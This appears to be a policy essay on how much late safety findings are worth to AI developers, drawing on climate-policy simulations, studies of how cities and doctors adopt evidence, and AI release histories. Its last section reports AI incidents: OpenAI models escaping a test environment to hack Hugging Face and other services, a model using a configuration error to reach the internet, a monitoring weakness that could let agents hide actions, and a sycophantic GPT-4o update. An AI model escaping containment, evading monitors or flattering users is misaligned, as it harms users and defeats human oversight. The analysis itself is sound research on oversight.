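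In an extension, waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, which is harder at higher levels. A speed limit is again the best guarantee. The extension matters for late safety research because a method for repairing a dangerous system could be useful even after everyone knows the system is dangerous.

### Which AI decisions can be undone

A model that assumes technology can only advance fits some AI decisions better than others. Decisions about deployment terms are the easiest to reverse. These terms include who gets access to an AI system, how much they can use it and which requests it refuses. A developer that runs the system on its own servers can change them quickly, though doing so will annoy some customers. The developer can't take back information the system has already given people. If looser terms let users obtain instructions for a cyberattack, tightening the terms later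 protects only against users who don't already have them.

Hosted access as a whole is harder to reverse. Developers can switch a model off, and have done so, but by then other companies may have built products on it. A rival may also have trained its own system on the model's answers, and that system will keep working after the original is switched off. A late finding can still prevent most of the harm if the harm depends on continued access.

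Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or change its terms. People can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards, so a safer version does not replace the flawed one for those who prefer it. The harm may still fade as better models or defences make the old model less useful to attackers. In that case, the theoretical model in which harm lasts forever overstates the loss, even though the release cannot be undone.

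Thieves who copy a developer's model weights create the same problem, even though no one decided to publish them. The developer may not know who has the copies, or even that they exist, which makes it harder for others to prepare. A theft could still do less harm than publication if the thieves keep the model to themselves. The relevant decision is how well to protect the weights, and the developer can revise it only until the theft. Holding back a release does not remove the risk, which begins when training produces something worth stealing.

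The extreme case is a lasting loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or shut down AI systems. The other mistakes leave people able to choose differently next time, but this one would take away those later choices, so the carry-over rate would be zero and the deadline argument would hold in full. If operators instead lose control of a system for an hour and then shut it down, they can apply what they learn to every later system.

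This ordering suggests doing the reversible things first. A developer that plans to publish weights can first offer hosted access and learn from real use before making the permanent decision. If hosted access reduces the loss from waiting from 2 to 1, waiting is better whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%, instead of 10%. The weights must still be secure, and users of the hosted model bear some risk in the meantime.

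A decision can also move along this scale after it is made. Suppose the harm of 20 from a flawed hosted model builds up evenly over a year. Withdrawal costs nothing at first, but the cost rises by 1 each month as customers come to rely on the model. A finding that arrives after three months is worth 0.3 × (15 − 3) = 3.6, and one that arrives after six months is worth 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2. The deadline for the decision is seven and a half months after release, when withdrawal begins to cost more than the harm it would prevent.

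Gans describes a similar problem for the whole field. By the time a harm appears, developers may have put so much work into one way of building AI that switching to a safer one is no longer practical. Public funding for alternatives that few companies use would make a later switch easier, even if one design dominates the market.

The developer can also extend its own deadline. If it asks customers to keep a backup system, and the cost of withdrawal then rises by only 0.5 a month, withdrawal makes sense until a little after nine months. A study due at eight months would then be worth 0.8 instead of nothing, so the arrangement is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.8. But the developer has to make it before customers become dependent, when it doesn't yet know whether the model has a flaw.

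## Climate models that let policy be revised

Governments deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions face a problem like the developer's. They don't know how much harm emissions will do, but they can tighten or loosen their policies as they learn more. Economists have used computer simulations since the early 1990s to study whether governments should therefore wait for better evidence.

Parson and Karwat (2011), in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*, attribute the difficulty of climate policy to a combination of delay and uncertainty. Governments could schedule all their emissions cuts today if they knew exactly how the climate would respond, or deal with each harm as it appeared if the climate responded at once. Because companies take years to replace power plants and factories, and the oceans delay the warming further, governments have to act before they know how the climate will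 respond and adjust afterwards. AI developers are in the same position when a flaw comes to light only after long use.

AI changes much faster than the climate, though. The simulations usually leave ten or twenty years between decisions, while a developer may release several models in a year. Most also have a single planner who decides for the whole world or all rich countries, whereas AI companies and governments decide separately and often compete.

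### A moderate or an aggressive start

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared two initial policies for the decade from 1992 to 2002. The moderate one relied on energy conservation alone, and the aggressive one also switched to other fuels. After either start, the simulation followed the cheapest policy that would keep warming within a chosen limit. Which start was better depended on that limit and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

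| Climate sensitivity | A moderate start is cheaper if the limit is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 2.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C |

Under a 2 °C limit, the aggressive start is cheaper at the two higher sensitivities, and the moderate start is cheaper at the two lower ones. Governments that chose the wrong start could still meet the limit, but they would pay more.

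Both starting policies involved some action. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued that research on cleaner technologies, institutional reform and technical aid to poorer countries mattered more in the near term than fixed targets and timetables. All three would make it easier to change policy later.

### Why being able to revise later does not justify waiting

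If late information keeps its value because decisions can be revised, a government or an AI developer might use this as an excuse to do nothing now and correct the mistake later. Webster (2000) examined the climate version of this excuse in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*.

In Webster's model, a planner makes two policy decisions. The planner learns the true damage from climate change before the second decision in one case and learns nothing in the other. If the best first policy differs between the two cases, the prospect of learning must be the reason.

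Webster proved that the best first policy is the same in both cases if it has no effect on later marginal costs, meaning the cost or damage from each further unit of emissions. If x₁ and x₂ are emissions now and later, and C₂ is the total cost in the later period, the condition is

∂²C₂ / ∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

If today's emissions will cause the same future damage whatever the planner chooses later, the planner should count that damage when choosing today's policy but has no reason to choose a weaker policy because more evidence is coming. This holds even if the damage is large.

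The AI developer's case illustrates both the rule and the exceptions. Suppose its next model may have a flaw that will do 20 units of harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Adding them next year will cost 10 units, or 5 if the developer hires a specialist team this year.

At a 30% chance of a flaw, the safeguards prevent 6 units of harm on average. If no study is coming, they are worth adding at a cost of 5 with the team but not at 10 without it, so the team is worth 6 − 5 = 1. If a study will reveal any flaw in time, the developer will add safeguards only to a flawed model. The team then saves 5 in 30% of cases, or 1.5 on average. If the team costs 1.2, the developer should hire it only if the study is coming, so in this case the prospect of learning is a reason to do more now.

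At a 60% chance of a flaw, the safeguards prevent 12 units of harm on average, so the developer will add them if there is no study, and the team saves 5. With a study, the developer will add them only if it finds a flaw, so the team saves 5 in only 60% of cases, or 3 on average. A team that costs 4 is therefore worth hiring only if no study is coming, so the prospect of learning is now a reason to do less. If the team didn't reduce next year's cost, the study wouldn't affect whether the developer should hire it.

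Webster found the same pattern in climate policy. The prospect of learning can call for stricter limits now if damage will probably be low but might be severe, and for looser limits if damage will probably be high but might be low. Quasi-option value can favour delaying either emissions or spending on cleaner equipment, since both are hard to undo.

He also ran a more detailed simulation built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with one policy for 2010–2019 and another for 2020–2100. Three inputs were uncertain, each with a 20% chance of taking its worse value: climate sensitivity, how quickly the oceans absorb heat and carbon, and how much economic damage warming does. The best first policy was to set no limits on emissions, with or without learning.

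For the second policy, there was an 80% chance that the evidence would justify higher emissions than the planner would have chosen without learning, and a 14% chance that it would justify lower ones. Information that arrived after the first decision was therefore very likely to change the second, even though the prospect of getting it had no effect on the first.

Setting no early limits was best in the simulation whether or not the planner would learn anything later, so the result doesn't support waiting for evidence. It came from the costs and damages Webster assumed. He concluded that people who argue about whether to wait for evidence really disagree about how much harm climate change will do and how much it costs to prevent.

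The prospect of learning hardly affected the best early policy in this simulation because early emissions were only weakly linked to later marginal costs. Webster found a difference only when he used probabilities far from what experts believed. He then added a stronger link, in which early limits encourage companies to invent cheaper ways to cut emissions. With this link, the prospect of learning made the best early limits stricter when expected damage was moderate and looser when it was high. He warned that most climate simulations left out links like this, so they could not be used to determine how much future learning should affect policy today.

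An AI developer that wants to put off a safeguard because it can add one later has to make a similar case. It could show either that the safeguard costs more than it is worth today, even counting later harm, or that adding it now would make a later correction more expensive. Expecting to know more next year does not by itself justify the delay.

### How quickly the evidence arrives

Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, varied the speed of learning in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy, with some quantities uncertain. The effect of learning on early policy depended strongly on whether the planner was weighing costs against benefits or trying to stay below a fixed temperature. Webster's earlier result suggests that this is because, under a fixed limit, each ton emitted now leaves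 less room for later emissions and makes later cuts more expensive.

Learning was also slower when it depended on real measurements. The simulated planner estimated climate sensitivity from temperatures, but slow warming could mean either that the climate was not very sensitive or that the oceans were absorbing heat quickly. Telling these apart took longer unless the planner also used other measurements, such as sea level.

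Progress on climate sensitivity has been slow in practice too. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fifth Assessment Report gave the same range that scientists had published almost 30 years earlier. In the paper's simulations, temperature and ocean measurements could distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5 °C from 3 °C by 2030, but 4.5 °C from 6 °C only by 2065, so the evidence took longest to arrive in the most dangerous cases. An AI planner who intends to wait for proof of a severe danger should check whether evidence of that danger would also arrive latest in the worst cases.

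*How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2024) studies a planner who doesn't yet know how much carbon the world can still emit. If the planner finds out late in the century, there is a small chance that very high carbon prices will be necessary. Because rapid change is also expensive, the cheapest strategy is then to invest more aggressively from the start.

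### Policies that are hard to change

Waiting also depends on governments being able to make large changes when the evidence justifies them. Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, doubted this. Governments signed an agreement in 1947 aimed at removing all barriers to international trade, and after 50 years they had made much progress but were still far from free trade. Webster thought large global emission cuts would be at least as ambitious as free trade.

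This tendency of early policies to limit later ones is called path dependence. Webster added it to a simulation with decisions in 2010 and 2030, in which the planner learned everything before the second decision. One version penalized policy changes in proportion to the square of their size. Another made the 2030 policy partly random, so the government might follow the evidence or might settle for something close to the existing policy.

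Without path dependence, the best carbon tax in 2010 was zero. When Webster added even a very small penalty, the best tax became $5 per ton of carbon, or about $1.40 per ton of carbon dioxide. With average economic growth, that tax would reduce emissions in 2030 by 5% and consumption by 0.05%. The policy is modest, but a government that already has a small tax can move to a large one more easily than one with none.

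Path dependence can also be a reason to start with a weaker policy. When Webster halved the cost of cutting emissions, the simulation without path dependence produced higher taxes from the beginning. Adding path dependence lowered the first tax, since a government that started too high would find it hard to lower the tax later. He admitted there was little guidance on how large to make the penalty, so the case for a moderate start is stronger than the case for any particular tax.

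For an AI regulator, the equivalent of the small tax might be a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents. The rule would prevent little harm directly, but it would give the regulator staff, legal powers and a supply of evidence, all of which would help if it later needed a stricter rule.

The simulation also estimated the cost of learning late. Without path dependence, when the planner could freely change course in 2030, knowing everything in 2010 instead of 2030 was worth $79 billion. That is the loss from making the first decision without the information. As path dependence went from having no influence on the 2030 policy to fully determining it, the value of knowing in 2010 fell by about half. At that extreme, a finding that arrived in 2030 would be worth nothing, because the government would ignore it.

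### What the models assume

Most of these simulations reduce a long series of choices to two decision dates. Parson and Karwat say this is probably the least serious of the simulations' simplifications. They expect that adding dates would change little unless modellers also linked the decisions.

A test by Webster suggests the number of dates may matter more than that. With three dates and no path dependence, a tax in 2010 was worthwhile only if the chance of severe damage was at least 50%, compared with about 20% with two dates. But he also changed the available policies and let the evidence arrive in two stages, so the extra date may not explain the whole difference. Moderate path dependence again justified an early tax, this time of $6 to $8.

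Most climate simulations are limited because they let the planner choose only how far to cut emissions. Parson and Karwat point out that governments can also influence later decisions directly by setting dates for reviewing a policy, paying for monitoring, or issuing long-lasting emission permits whose owners will lose money if a later government loosens the limits. Review dates involve a trade-off, because frequent changes discourage long-term investment while rare ones leave bad policies in place.

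In the simulations, learning also tends to be free, complete and on time. In reality, new evidence can lead people further from the truth for years or even decades. Parson and Karwat give as examples forecasts of ozone loss and of the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007), in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, also warn that the climate can change abruptly with only subtle warning signs, so a planner could pass a threshold before noticing it.

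Models with a single planner also leave out the problem of cooperation. Better information can't make a single rational planner worse off on average, but Parson and Karwat report that it can hurt a group of governments, because the prospect of learning can hinder cooperation. For example, countries that don't know which of them will suffer most may agree to share the burden, but those that learn they will suffer less may then refuse. AI companies might likewise accept a common limit while they don't know which of them will fall behind, and the agreement could break down once they find out.

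The planner in these simulations also notices the evidence and usually acts on it, so uptake is at or near 100% by assumption. Webster's version in which chance affects the 2030 decision is a partial exception, but he had to choose how often the government would follow the evidence. Researchers can use a simulation to calculate what a given level of uptake implies, but to find the actual level they have to look at what decision-makers did when late evidence reached them.

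## Evidence that reached officials and doctors after they had acted

Officials and doctors, unlike the planner in a climate simulation, may never hear of a finding, or may accept it without changing what they do. Economists have measured how often evidence changes what local governments do. In medicine, the results of some large trials have come out long after doctors had settled on a treatment.

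### Tax reminders in Brazil

Trials in several countries have found that more people pay their taxes on time if the government sends them a reminder letter. In late 2016, when newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors met for a training convention, most of their towns still sent no reminders. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used the convention to test whether telling mayors about the research would lead more towns to send them.

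The researchers chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session. The presenter showed a sample letter, explained the results of the trials, one of which was 20 years old, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns and asked whether they now sent reminders.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been more interested than the rest. The researchers therefore compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones and attributed the difference to the mayors who attended. Among uninvited towns, 32% used reminders. The researchers estimated that attending raised a town's chance of using them by about 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited towns, the increase was about 4 points.

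The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. But tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, and the officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate. Only the mayors had received invitations, so the information had apparently spread within the town hall.

Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the evidence persuaded the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or followed what looked like a recommendation from an organisation they trusted. The policy was also easy to adopt, since letters are cheap and cause little political trouble. Still, the result shows that an old finding can change a settled practice when the choice recurs every tax year. A town that had never sent reminders had lost some revenue, but it could still send them the next year.

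### What American cities kept

The Brazilian experiment covered one policy that researchers already knew to be effective. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) looked at 73 trials, some with good results and some with bad. Thirty US cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or other message, such as clearer wording on a notice about an unpaid fine.

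Starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted every city department involved and asked what it had sent since its trial. In 20 of the 73 cases (27%), the department had used one of the new versions. This is low given that the cities' own staff had helped design the messages, dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and received a short report and a presentation of the results.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25% of those that had no effect or made things worse. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial.

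| Type of message | Trials | Adopted | Share of possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing message | 21 | 14 (67%) | 71% |
| New message | 52 | 6 (12%) | 13% |
| All | 73 | 20 (27%) | 33% |

The last column assumes that each message would have remained as effective as it was in the trial. The late finding about the AI model would be worth 15.4 if the developer always acted on it, 10.3 if the developer acted on it 67% of the time, and 1.8 if the developer acted on it 12% of the time.

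After 46 of the 52 trials of new messages, the city sent nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap between new and existing messages mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a notice every year has staff and a routine for it, so changing the wording takes little effort. A new message will stop after the trial unless someone takes on the job of sending it. The gap was about as wide for emails and texts, so postage doesn't explain it.

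Evidence seemed to matter more where this obstacle was absent. Among the existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the versions with statistically significant results and 45% of the others. There were only 21 trials, so this pattern could be partly chance.

City staff said that the most helpful thing for adopting a successful message would be for senior decision-makers to make it a priority. They rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful.

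Nobody assigned cities at random to test existing or new messages, so the two groups of trials may differ in other ways. However, the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and when they allowed for the policy area and the size of the effect. A group of 118 forecasters, mostly researchers, came close on the overall rate, predicting 32%, but they expected existing messages to lead by only 11 points, when the actual gap was 55.

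Other studies show signs of the same pattern. Among projects funded by the US aid agency USAID, those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper to expand. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of towns already sending letters to improve those letters, but only about 3% of towns to make other changes. The 42% figure is very uncertain, and a different model fits the data at least as well.

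Uptake varied widely in the other studies they collected. None of the 10 branches of a US car rental firm adopted a pricing change that researchers had tested. In India, 28 textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. After trying out policies in some regions, the Chinese government extended 54% of them to the whole country. These studies defined adoption differently, so an average of their rates would mean little. But they give no reason to assume that people will act on a finding just because it is sound.

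### How people respond to bad news

A late finding is often bad news for the people who could use it, since it may mean that something they chose is harmful or doesn't work. If they give bad news less weight than good news, they will be slower to correct mistakes than to repeat successes.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this with 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly at workshops or at headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who worked on aid programmes. Each participant estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw some hypothetical study results, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers calculated the weight that the person had put on the results:

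weight = (new estimate − old estimate) / (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expected a gain of 2 points, saw a result of 4 and then expected 3 had given the study a weight of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the weight should depend on how certain the person was to begin with and how precise the study is:

weight = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the person's original belief, a measure of how unsure they were, and S is the variance of the study result. If the two are equal, the weight should be 0.5. If the person was surer, with a V only a quarter of S, it should be 0.2.

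The researchers randomly showed people results above or below what they had expected. When the researchers left out only the most extreme answers, they found that people gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. When they kept only answers with weights between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance. People also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. In a simulation based on these estimates, someone who had read six studies would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points instead of 4.1, and would be too confident in that estimate.

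Hjort and colleagues found no such bias in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, who read about real studies of programmes for young children. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their original estimate to the study's result, whether the news was good or bad. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. It isn't clear why the two experiments' findings differ, though one used hypothetical results and the other used real ones.

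Neither experiment asked people to judge a policy they had chosen themselves, as an AI developer does after a release. Having to admit a mistake might make bad news harder to accept, but these studies can't show how much harder. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did but were surer of their original estimates. Someone who is surer of an estimate should give a new study less weight, even without any bias against bad news.

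The same study tested whether evidence affects decisions about money. In one part, 308 participants divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. People who saw better results for cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money, which left most of the allocation unchanged.

### Hormone therapy after 2002

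Doctors had prescribed hormones to women after menopause for decades before a large trial tested whether the treatment prevented chronic disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, ran two hormone trials. One tested oestrogen alone on 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The other tested oestrogen with progestin on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, who were recruited between 1993 and 1998. According to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*, the combined-hormone trial ended early because the women taking the hormones had a higher risk of breast cancer.

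The results of the combined trial came out in 2002, after doctors had already written millions of prescriptions, but the gynaecologist Andrew Kaunitz wrote that hormone use among American women "plummeted" afterwards. Doctors could stop recommending the treatment to new patients, and women already taking it could stop.

In *Economic Return From the Women’s Health Initiative Estrogen Plus Progestin Clinical Trial*, Roth, Etzioni and colleagues (2014) estimated the value of this change. They compared health and costs under actual hormone use after the trial with a scenario in which use had continued on its earlier path. The trial cost $260 million in 2012 dollars. Fred Hutch (2014), the cancer research centre that announced the study, put the net return at $37.1 billion, or about $140 for every dollar spent.

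The benefits included 126,000 fewer cases of breast cancer and 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease, but there were also 263,000 more fractures, because the hormones protect bones. *What is the clinical and economic return on taxpayers’ $260M investment* (2014), a summary in the medical magazine OBG Management, gives a net return with a 95% interval from $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion.

That interval doesn't account for the possibility that hormone use would have fallen without the trial. Roth and colleagues had to guess what doctors would otherwise have done, and some of them had led the trial. But even if the trial caused only a tenth of the estimated benefit, it would still have returned roughly $14 for every dollar spent.

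Some women probably gave up a treatment that suited them. Use of oestrogen alone also fell, according to Kaunitz, although the separate trial of that treatment was still running in 2002. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* (Roehm, 2015) found that women who started oestrogen alone in their fifties did better than those on a placebo, with one fewer heart attack over 13 years for every 76 women treated. Roehm warned that a result from one age group isn't enough to justify recommending the treatment for prevention.

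Age may matter for the combined treatment too. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the programme started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. Doctors who applied the 2002 result to every patient and every kind of hormone went beyond the evidence, which shows that a large correction made after a late finding may itself need correcting.

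### Why stents were different

Another late trial had less effect on practice. COURAGE, published in 2007, studied patients with stable heart disease. It compared drug treatment alone with drugs plus a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Adding a stent did not reduce deaths or heart attacks. Cardiologists became somewhat more cautious about using stents in these patients, but many patients still received one without first trying the full recommended drug treatment.

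Doctors decide again with each new patient whether to prescribe hormones or fit a stent, so the number of remaining decisions can't explain the difference. Money may explain it. Doctors who stopped prescribing hormones lost little income. The manufacturer lost a lot, but it didn't write the prescriptions. Many cardiologists and hospitals earn money by fitting stents, so they would lose income if they fitted fewer.

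The results differed too. The hormone trial found that a treatment meant to keep healthy women well could cause cancer, which is a clear reason to stop using it. COURAGE found that stents had no advantage on the most serious outcomes but relieved some patients' chest pain sooner, so a cardiologist could accept the result and still have a medical reason to fit one. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference in doctors' responses came from money and how much from the evidence.

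Changing treatment was also easier with hormones, because a woman could stop taking the pills. Cardiologists can't usefully undo a stent operation, so the trial could help only later patients. Even for those patients, using fewer stents meant persuading them to rely on drugs and arranging follow-up care.

### Developers and regulators

Like doctors and cities, AI developers face the same kinds of decisions repeatedly, in their case with each new model. Legislators may wait years before returning to a subject, but the officials who enforce a law repeatedly choose which cases to investigate and what evidence to demand.

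The effort needed to act on a finding varies more. A developer can easily change which requests a hosted model refuses, but replacing a training method may mean repeating months of work. A regulator may only need to add a question to an existing form, or may have to write a new rule and defend it in court.

A flaw that anyone can reproduce gives a developer a clear result to act on. Evidence that a model may cause harm over several years is easier to dispute, and staff can argue that the next model will behave differently. Regulators may also depend on the developer for the data they need to check a claim.

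Developers differ most from the Brazilian mayors in their financial incentives. A company that must withdraw or restrict a model also earns money from it, much as hospitals earn money from fitting stents. A serious flaw can also drive customers away, so a developer's interests don't always favour ignoring the evidence. Regulators don't lose sales when they act, but they may lack staff or face pressure from companies that would lose sales.

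The results from the American cities suggest that researchers who expect to finish late may have a better chance of getting their findings used if they propose a change to something a developer already does. A developer that tests its models for help with cyberattacks can add the homework trick from the June study to those tests, while an entirely new kind of test would need a budget and someone to run it before every release. The cities' rates of 67% and 12% shouldn't be used as forecasts for AI, because a reminder about a water bill involves much less money and risk than a model release.

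There is no known comparable experiment on AI developers or regulators. The closest study in DellaVigna and colleagues' list of uptake studies trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers in AI and measured their support for using it in policy. There is little evidence about companies in general because they rarely give outsiders complete records of their internal experiments. The forecasters expected companies to adopt evidence more often than cities do, but DellaVigna and colleagues suspect inertia is a problem in companies too.

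None of these studies measured the effect of lateness itself. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same finding to some decision-makers before they chose and to others afterwards, then compare how many acted on it. Such an experiment would need a large sample, since the Brazilian experiment could barely detect a 10-point effect with more than 1,400 towns in its final survey. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so researchers studying them have to rely on the record of individual decisions. An experiment might be possible with the many companies that buy AI systems.

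## What AI developers changed between one model and the next

AI developers publish their release dates, and they sometimes explain what they changed after a mistake. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both revised important decisions.

### How often the decision comes round

The table shows some of the two companies' releases since April 2025. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's index of releases and Anthropic's *Announcements*. The date for GPT-5.2 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the month for Haiku 5.5 comes from CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

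| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI | Update to GPT-4o |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
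| October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 26 October 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, came out 56 days after GPT-5.6. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days later, as its first upgrade. At that pace, a study six months late misses about three of OpenAI's top models. With the carry-over rate of 0.72 from the earlier example, it would lose 63% of its value.

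Some of these decisions are much smaller than others. GPT-6.1 Sol followed GPT-6 Sol after only a week. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore decided separately who could use each version. Developers also change models without renaming them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

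The lead in the field changes quickly too. Epoch AI combines many test results into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest stay after GPT-4's was just over three months. Companies also release models that never take first place, so they make more release decisions than this count suggests.

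Developers usually compare a new model with the one before it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 showed less undesirable behaviour overall than Sonnet 4.6. American cities found it easiest to fit new evidence into practices they already had, and routine tests like these are that kind of practice for AI developers.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

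OpenAI had some warning before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style but hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, and its other tests missed the problem. Users rated the update well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and this persuaded OpenAI to release it.

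OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. The guide didn't prevent the release, because the people testing the update had no instructions to check for sycophancy.

The users' complaints revealed a flaw in one version of GPT-4o, which mattered only until OpenAI replaced that version, and a weakness in how OpenAI approved updates, which could affect every later release. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it did with other safety risks. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives its models.

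The rollback began so soon that it probably prevented most of the harm. The remaining harm could still have been serious, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also couldn't undo anything a user had already done on the model's advice.

This mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had an earlier version, and because users noticed the flattery within days. If the update had instead slowly made people more dependent on the chatbot, users might not have noticed, and OpenAI would have had less reason to act.

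### Two pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced stricter security standards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When it announced the pause in August, it was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

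The attack may not have been the only reason for the pause. In its August announcement, OpenAI also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research and the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It said its safeguards had to stay ahead of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

In September, OpenAI presented the pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop work whenever it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But OpenAI itself judges which risks are unacceptable, and the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, so other research continued.

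Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access for the models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

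It is hard to say how much OpenAI learned from the July attack. The company spent part of August strengthening its research environments, but a configuration error still let a model onto the internet in September. OpenAI said it had contained that incident, and it responded with a broader restriction, so the general lesson that a model might escape seems to have carried over from July.

OpenAI also received findings from two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. On 22 October, they reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

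This review is the closest real case to the June study in the earlier example, because outside researchers found problems in a system a developer was already using. If OpenAI uses the same monitoring systems for several models, the repairs protect later models too.

In OpenAI's own tests, its agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody then knew that the flaw was a security risk, and months later the project still hadn't released a version that included the fix. It released one after OpenAI reported the flaw. The late finding was useful because it gave Brotli's developers a reason to distribute a fix they had already made.

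After the July attack, OpenAI also began reviewing its models' past actions, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A warning that comes after an intrusion can still help an organisation find out how the agents got in and prevent another one.

### The release OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

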